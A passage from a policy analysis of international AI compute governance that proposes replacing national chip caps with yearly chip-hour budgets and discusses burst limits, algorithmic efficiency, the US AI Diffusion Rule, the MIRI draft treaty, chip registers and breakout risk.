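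Spending could serve as a check if providers refused. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 based on its disclosed power capacity, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The spending method divides a firm's annual rate of spending by the price of running one H100e for a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing in King's lower bound would cost Chinese firms about $12 billion a year, and the computing in ChinaTalk's estimate about $18 billion. Figures from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent on their spending on foreign AI computing could help show which is closer, although discounts and unused reservations would make the result less precise.

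Nvidia's published sales figures are less useful because they group sales by billing address. *Caijing* reports that customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the chips billed there go elsewhere. Delivery records with serial numbers would help more with the location total because they would show which chips had gone missing, but they wouldn't show who was renting the rest.

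Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule requires data centres with large Chinese customers to get licences, so BIS may soon receive some of the missing customer data. The applications would presumably describe the customers and the chips involved. They would not cover rentals below the threshold of about 758 H100s, or data centres that stopped serving Chinese firms or ignored the rule. But a published total, even without company names, would be the first official figure for a large part of this trade.

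## Turning a cap on chips into a budget of use

A limit on the AI chips inside China would not cover the roughly one million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad. An agreement could cover them by replacing the cap on chips with a yearly budget of chip-hours that a state's firms may use anywhere in the world. Converting the cap to a budget is simple arithmetic, but a yearly budget would let firms use far more chips at once than a cap would. No agreement has such a budget yet. Existing designs limit or register installed chips, and parts of them could work alongside a budget.

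### From a cap to a yearly budget

Take a state that would otherwise have a cap of 100,000 H100e. Its budget is the computing that those chips could provide in a year:

1. Over 8,760 hours, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours.
2. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
3. At 40% utilization, it comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

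The agreement should set the budget itself in chip-hours, which providers already record.

A budget is slightly more generous than the cap it replaces, because a cap counts chips even when they are broken or have no customer, while a budget counts only the hours that firms rent or reserve. If a tenth of the 100,000 chips would normally be out of service or unrented, the cap would have allowed only 788 million chip-hours of use. Negotiators could reduce the budget by a tenth to match.

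The size of a state's budget can depend heavily on whether negotiators start from the chips it hosts or the chips its firms use. By ChinaTalk's figures, China hosts about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, while Chinese firms have about 2.8 million worldwide. If negotiators based the budget on the first figure, Chinese firms would have to cut their use by 36%. A country whose chips mostly serve foreign customers would get far more hours than its own firms needed. Negotiators should therefore base budgets on each state's use, not on the chips it hosts.

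### Ten times the chips for a tenth of the year

A budget of 876 million chip-hours can run 100,000 chips for a year or a million chips for 36.5 days. If a firm used it all on one training run, it could do the same 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations either way, but the million chips would finish in five weeks instead of a year. A yearly total therefore limits how much computing goes into a model, but not how fast the firm trains it. For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and three days on a million.

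Speed matters because other states need time to notice a dangerous project and respond. Half-yearly reports would be too infrequent to catch a five-week run in time. A state could also use a burst to run models. At the rates in the earlier API example, a million H100e could run about 4 million to 30 million AI agents at once.

Renting a million connected chips for five weeks would be hard today, because even the largest joint cluster of ByteDance and Oracle is smaller than that and providers generally want long contracts for big clusters. A less extreme burst, such as 300,000 chips for four months, is more realistic. A state could also prepare a burst at home. Its cloud companies could rent a million chips to foreigners for most of the year, when the hours would count toward other states, and then give all the chips to a domestic firm for 36.5 days.

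### Four ways to limit a burst

The table shows how long a state with this budget could run a million H100e under different rules, and how much computing it could do in that time at 40% utilization.

| Rule | Longest use of a million H100e | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 36.5 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Yearly budget plus an unused year carried over | 73 days | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Quarterly budgets | 9 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
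| Monthly budgets | 3 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Yearly budget with a quarter of it for training | 9 days of training | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Ceiling of 200,000 H100e at once | Not allowed | None |

Shorter accounting periods reduce the burst in proportion, but even a monthly budget is enough for a three-day run of 10²⁶ operations. A firm can also double its time by starting just before the end of one period and finishing in the next. A rolling limit, which applies to any 30 days in a row, would prevent this. But short periods suit steady work, such as answering API requests, much better than training. If training clusters are busy for only about four months a year, as ChinaTalk assumes, a monthly budget would leave developers short of hours in those months and with unused hours in the others.

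A ceiling on simultaneous use limits speed directly. If the state's firms could use no more than 200,000 H100e at once, they would need at least half a year to use up the budget, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 15 days. The ceiling has to be higher than 100,000, because at 100,000 it would be a cap on the chips in use and the yearly budget would add nothing.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that pair a limit on total operations with one on speed. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit more than 10²⁷ operations or 10¹⁹ operations a second. *Keep the Future Human* would set the same limit on the total but a higher one on speed, 10²⁰ operations a second. At the lower speed, about that of 10,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take over three years. At the higher speed it would take 116 days. A yearly budget for a state could pair the same kinds of limit, though neither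 proposal sets such a budget.

A ceiling is harder to check than a total, because a state's firms may rent from many providers in several countries. Each provider would have to report chip-hours by day so that auditors could add up each day's rentals. The auditors would discover a breach only afterwards, though they could get some warning of large contracts from the list of outstanding reservations.

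A ban on carrying over unused hours stops states from saving up for a burst. Without the ban, a state that used half its budget for four years could run a million H100e for 110 days in the fifth. Buying other states' unused hours would allow much the same burst. However, the ban may lead firms to use hours wastefully in December because they would otherwise expire. It also doesn't prevent bursts within a year, or stop a firm from using one year's budget in late December and the next year's in January.

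Separate allowances for training and inference would let a state run existing models widely while limiting its training of new ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from inference using power use and similar readings if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive them. They consider limits on the connections between chips more promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection can carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not have to see any code.

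An agreement could count hours toward the inference allowance only if they came from machines limited to slow connections. But modern training often includes long periods in which a model generates answers and a program scores them. These machines could do that part, so some training would still be counted as inference.

A yearly budget with a ceiling and no carry-over is probably the best combination for now. The members could add a separate training allowance once inspectors have tested the connection limits.

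### Better chips and better algorithms

A budget in H100e already adjusts for faster chips, because an hour on a newer chip uses up more of it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that a cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. If chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, the same cap would allow about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. CSIS concludes that such caps become more restrictive over time, but the amount of computing they allow does not fall. A state with a fixed cap only falls behind countries whose computing keeps growing.

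The conversion still depends on the measure of speed. In CSIS's figures, a GB300 chip equals 3.8 H100s, but its 16-bit speed is only about 2.5 times an H100's. The figures differ presumably because the US measure, TPP, counts the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic. An hour on a GB300 would use about 50% more of a budget based on TPP than of one based on 16-bit speed.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. More recently, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The table shows how far the budget would have to fall to keep the capability developers could reach within it constant.

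| Years after the start | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 876 million chip-hours | 876 million chip-hours |
| 1 | 292 million | 146 million |
| 2 | 97 million | 24 million |
| 3 | 32 million | 4 million |

Under the sixfold estimate, the state's firms would have the equivalent of about 460 H100s after three years. That would stop much of their ordinary business, including the use of models that everyone considers safe. It makes more sense to keep the national budget fairly stable and lower the limit on individual training runs, since the concern is what a single run can produce.

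Progress is also too uneven for a fixed schedule of cuts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. The panel would use a broad set of tests and lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less computing than earlier models needed. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council of leading states approved it.

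Lower limits eventually become impossible to enforce. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, less than one H100 could do the work of a 16-H100 cluster after three years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well. They acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but expect consumer computers to become dangerous without them.

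### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came close to imposing national chip caps with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule allowed 18 close partners, such as Japan and the UK, to import advanced chips freely, and it effectively barred China and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries had a cap, which *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) puts at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for 2025–2027. A country could get up to twice as much by aligning its export controls with those of the United States.

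The cap applied to the whole three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 could import no more until after 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100e did not count. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the agency would count exports from 1 January 2025, so chips already in the country were apparently left out. The rule therefore limited how many chips a country could add, regardless of how much anyone used them.

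Cloud companies could get their own limits if they passed a US security review. The table uses Malaysia as the host.

| Owner of the chips | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company without special approval | Its chips count toward Malaysia's cap of about 50,000 H100e |
| Approved company from the United States or a close partner | At most 7% of its chips in Malaysia and 25% in all capped countries together |
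| Approved company from a capped country | Its own cap in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027 |

American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. An American cloud company with 2 million H100e worldwide could have put 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times the country's own cap. If it had doubled its fleet, it could have put 280,000 there. The percentages kept most chips in the United States and partner countries, but they did not set a fixed limit on the number in any other country.

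All of these limits counted a chip the same way whether a Malaysian start-up or a Chinese firm rented it, although the rule required approved companies to check their customers and tell the US government about very large training runs. CSIS cites a forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If all of that power went to AI chips, it could run about 760,000 H100e, or 15 times Malaysia's cap. With a budget of use, Malaysia would have had 438 million chip-hours a year for its own firms, and ByteDance's hours would have counted toward China.

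The government dropped the rule before anyone could see whether such caps work. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. CSIS had also expected resentment and warned that some capped countries might develop their own AI industry outside US control. States that negotiated their budgets would have less reason for resentment, but they could still object to a low figure.

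US policy has since moved toward the renter with the Commerce rule of November 2026, but that rule gives no country a budget.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets no national quota for chips or use. It is meant to prevent any state from building superintelligent AI, so it requires hardware to be registered and limits each training run.

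Members would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities and register it. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available, and members would update it every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

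A low enough limit on a cluster's speed also limits the total computing it can do, which is the reverse of the burst problem. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, does about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone using it could do a small training run but would find a forbidden one impractical.

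At 40% utilization, a budget of 876 million chip-hours would cover more than 1,200 runs of 10²⁴ operations each. A state could stay within its budget and still break the draft's main rule many times, so a budget can't replace a limit on individual runs.

The draft puts few restrictions on foreign users. Non-members normally couldn't buy AI chips from members, but they could rent monitored ones. The draft's commentary mentions a ban on renting, or on using models through APIs, only as a possible further step, though Koopmanschap and Barten count the draft as restricting such rentals.

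When a renter comes from another member state, the draft doesn't need to decide whose computing it is. If a Chinese firm planned a run of 10²³ operations in Malaysia, both countries might have to report it, since the firm is Chinese and the machines are in Malaysia. A duplicate report would do no harm, because the limit applies to each run and nobody adds up national totals. States need rules to attribute computing and prevent double counting only when they divide a quantity of computing among themselves.

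The draft could also increase remote use, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored data centre. If that data centre were in another country, the register would no longer show which state's firms used the chips.

### Inspection and breakout

Installed chips are easier to check than hours of use because inspectors can recount chips but can check past use only through records. However, inspectors first have to find the chips, and satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100e. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100e may have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

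Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state deliberately hiding its chips could have secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could supply 876 million chip-hours a year, doubling the budget in the example. A cluster of 10,000 could supply 88 million, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Neither would appear in a use account, so a complete account depends on finding all the chips.

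A count of installed chips also shows what a state could do if it left the agreement. Suppose state X hosts a million H100e, of which its own firms use 50,000 and foreign firms rent the rest. State Y hosts none, and its firms rent 200,000 abroad.

| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly entry in a use account | 438 million chip-hours | 1.75 billion chip-hours |
| Chips it could seize on leaving | 1 million H100e | None |
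| Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations after leaving | 3 days | Not possible without new chips |

Y uses four times as much computing as X. But if both left the agreement, X could take over the machines it rents to foreign customers, while providers could cut Y off. A use account alone would therefore direct the most attention to Y, the less dangerous of the two.

Scher and colleagues call this risk breakout. Their draft allows the council to limit the world's yearly chip production, so that states can't stockpile chips and then leave. It also treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a factory can supply a state for many years after the state leaves. They mention the view that even existing chips leave other states too little time to react, and that destroying these chips could extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because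 people can use them safely under monitoring.

The argument for counting by location would weaken if other states could switch the chips off, because X would gain little by seizing a million chips that no longer worked. The draft lists remote deactivation among its possible methods, but Scher and colleagues think secure controls of this kind need another two to five years of development, plus time to install them. Physical possession matters a great deal until those controls are in place.

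In normal times, counting use works better, because under a cap by location Y's count would be zero no matter how many models its firms trained abroad. Y would also keep those models after leaving the agreement. Counting use therefore measures the danger from what a state's firms are building now, while counting by location measures the danger from what a host could build later.

### A chip register and a use account

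An agreement could keep both counts but apply the budget only to use. The design below is hypothetical, though its register resembles the one in the MIRI draft.

| Part | What members report | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, by location | Site, owner, chip types and serial numbers, every 90 days | The total supply, and how much each host could seize | Who uses the chips |
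| Use account, by renter | Chip-hours for each renting state, by day, every month | Whether each state keeps to its budget and ceiling | Hidden chips, and what the chips computed |
| Limit on training runs | Planned operations for each large run | Whether one model gets too much computing | A state's total use |

The first two parts can be checked against each other. Suppose the register lists 150,000 H100e in a host state, which provide 108 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Firms from state A rent all the chips for the first 15 days, or 54 million chip-hours. Over the other 15 days, domestic firms use 36 million, firms from state C use 14 million, and 4 million are idle. These entries add up to 108 million, so no hours are missing.

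A's total for the month is equivalent to only 75,000 chips running continuously, but the daily figures show that its firms rented 150,000 at once. If they also rented 60,000 in another country on the same days, A exceeded its ceiling of 200,000. Neither host could have known this from its own records, so the agreement would need a central office to combine the records of both.

The register wouldn't limit how many chips a state could host, since that would again count ByteDance's computing against Malaysia. Hosting many chips could instead trigger extra safeguards. For example, a state that hosted more than three times as many chips as its budget could keep running might have to accept permanent foreign inspectors, and remote deactivation once it was secure. State X would then have to accept these safeguards unless its budget covered at least a third of a million chips. Some hosts would find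 them intrusive, but could avoid them by building fewer data centres for foreign customers.

The register could start with larger clusters than the 16 H100e in the MIRI draft. A cluster of 1,000 H100e uses about 1% of the example budget in a year, so missing a few would hardly change a state's total. But 100 such clusters would supply the whole budget, and a limit of 10²⁴ operations on training runs would require a much lower threshold. The right threshold therefore depends on how strict the third part is.

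The register should come first, because auditors need it to check the use account. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could declare data centres above 100,000 H100e within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. They warn that a gradual start gives states more time to hide chips. Members could then report use for a year before the budgets became binding, which would give them real figures to negotiate from. But firms would have a reason to rent more than they needed that year, to secure a higher budget, so negotiators might do better to use billing records from before the talks began.
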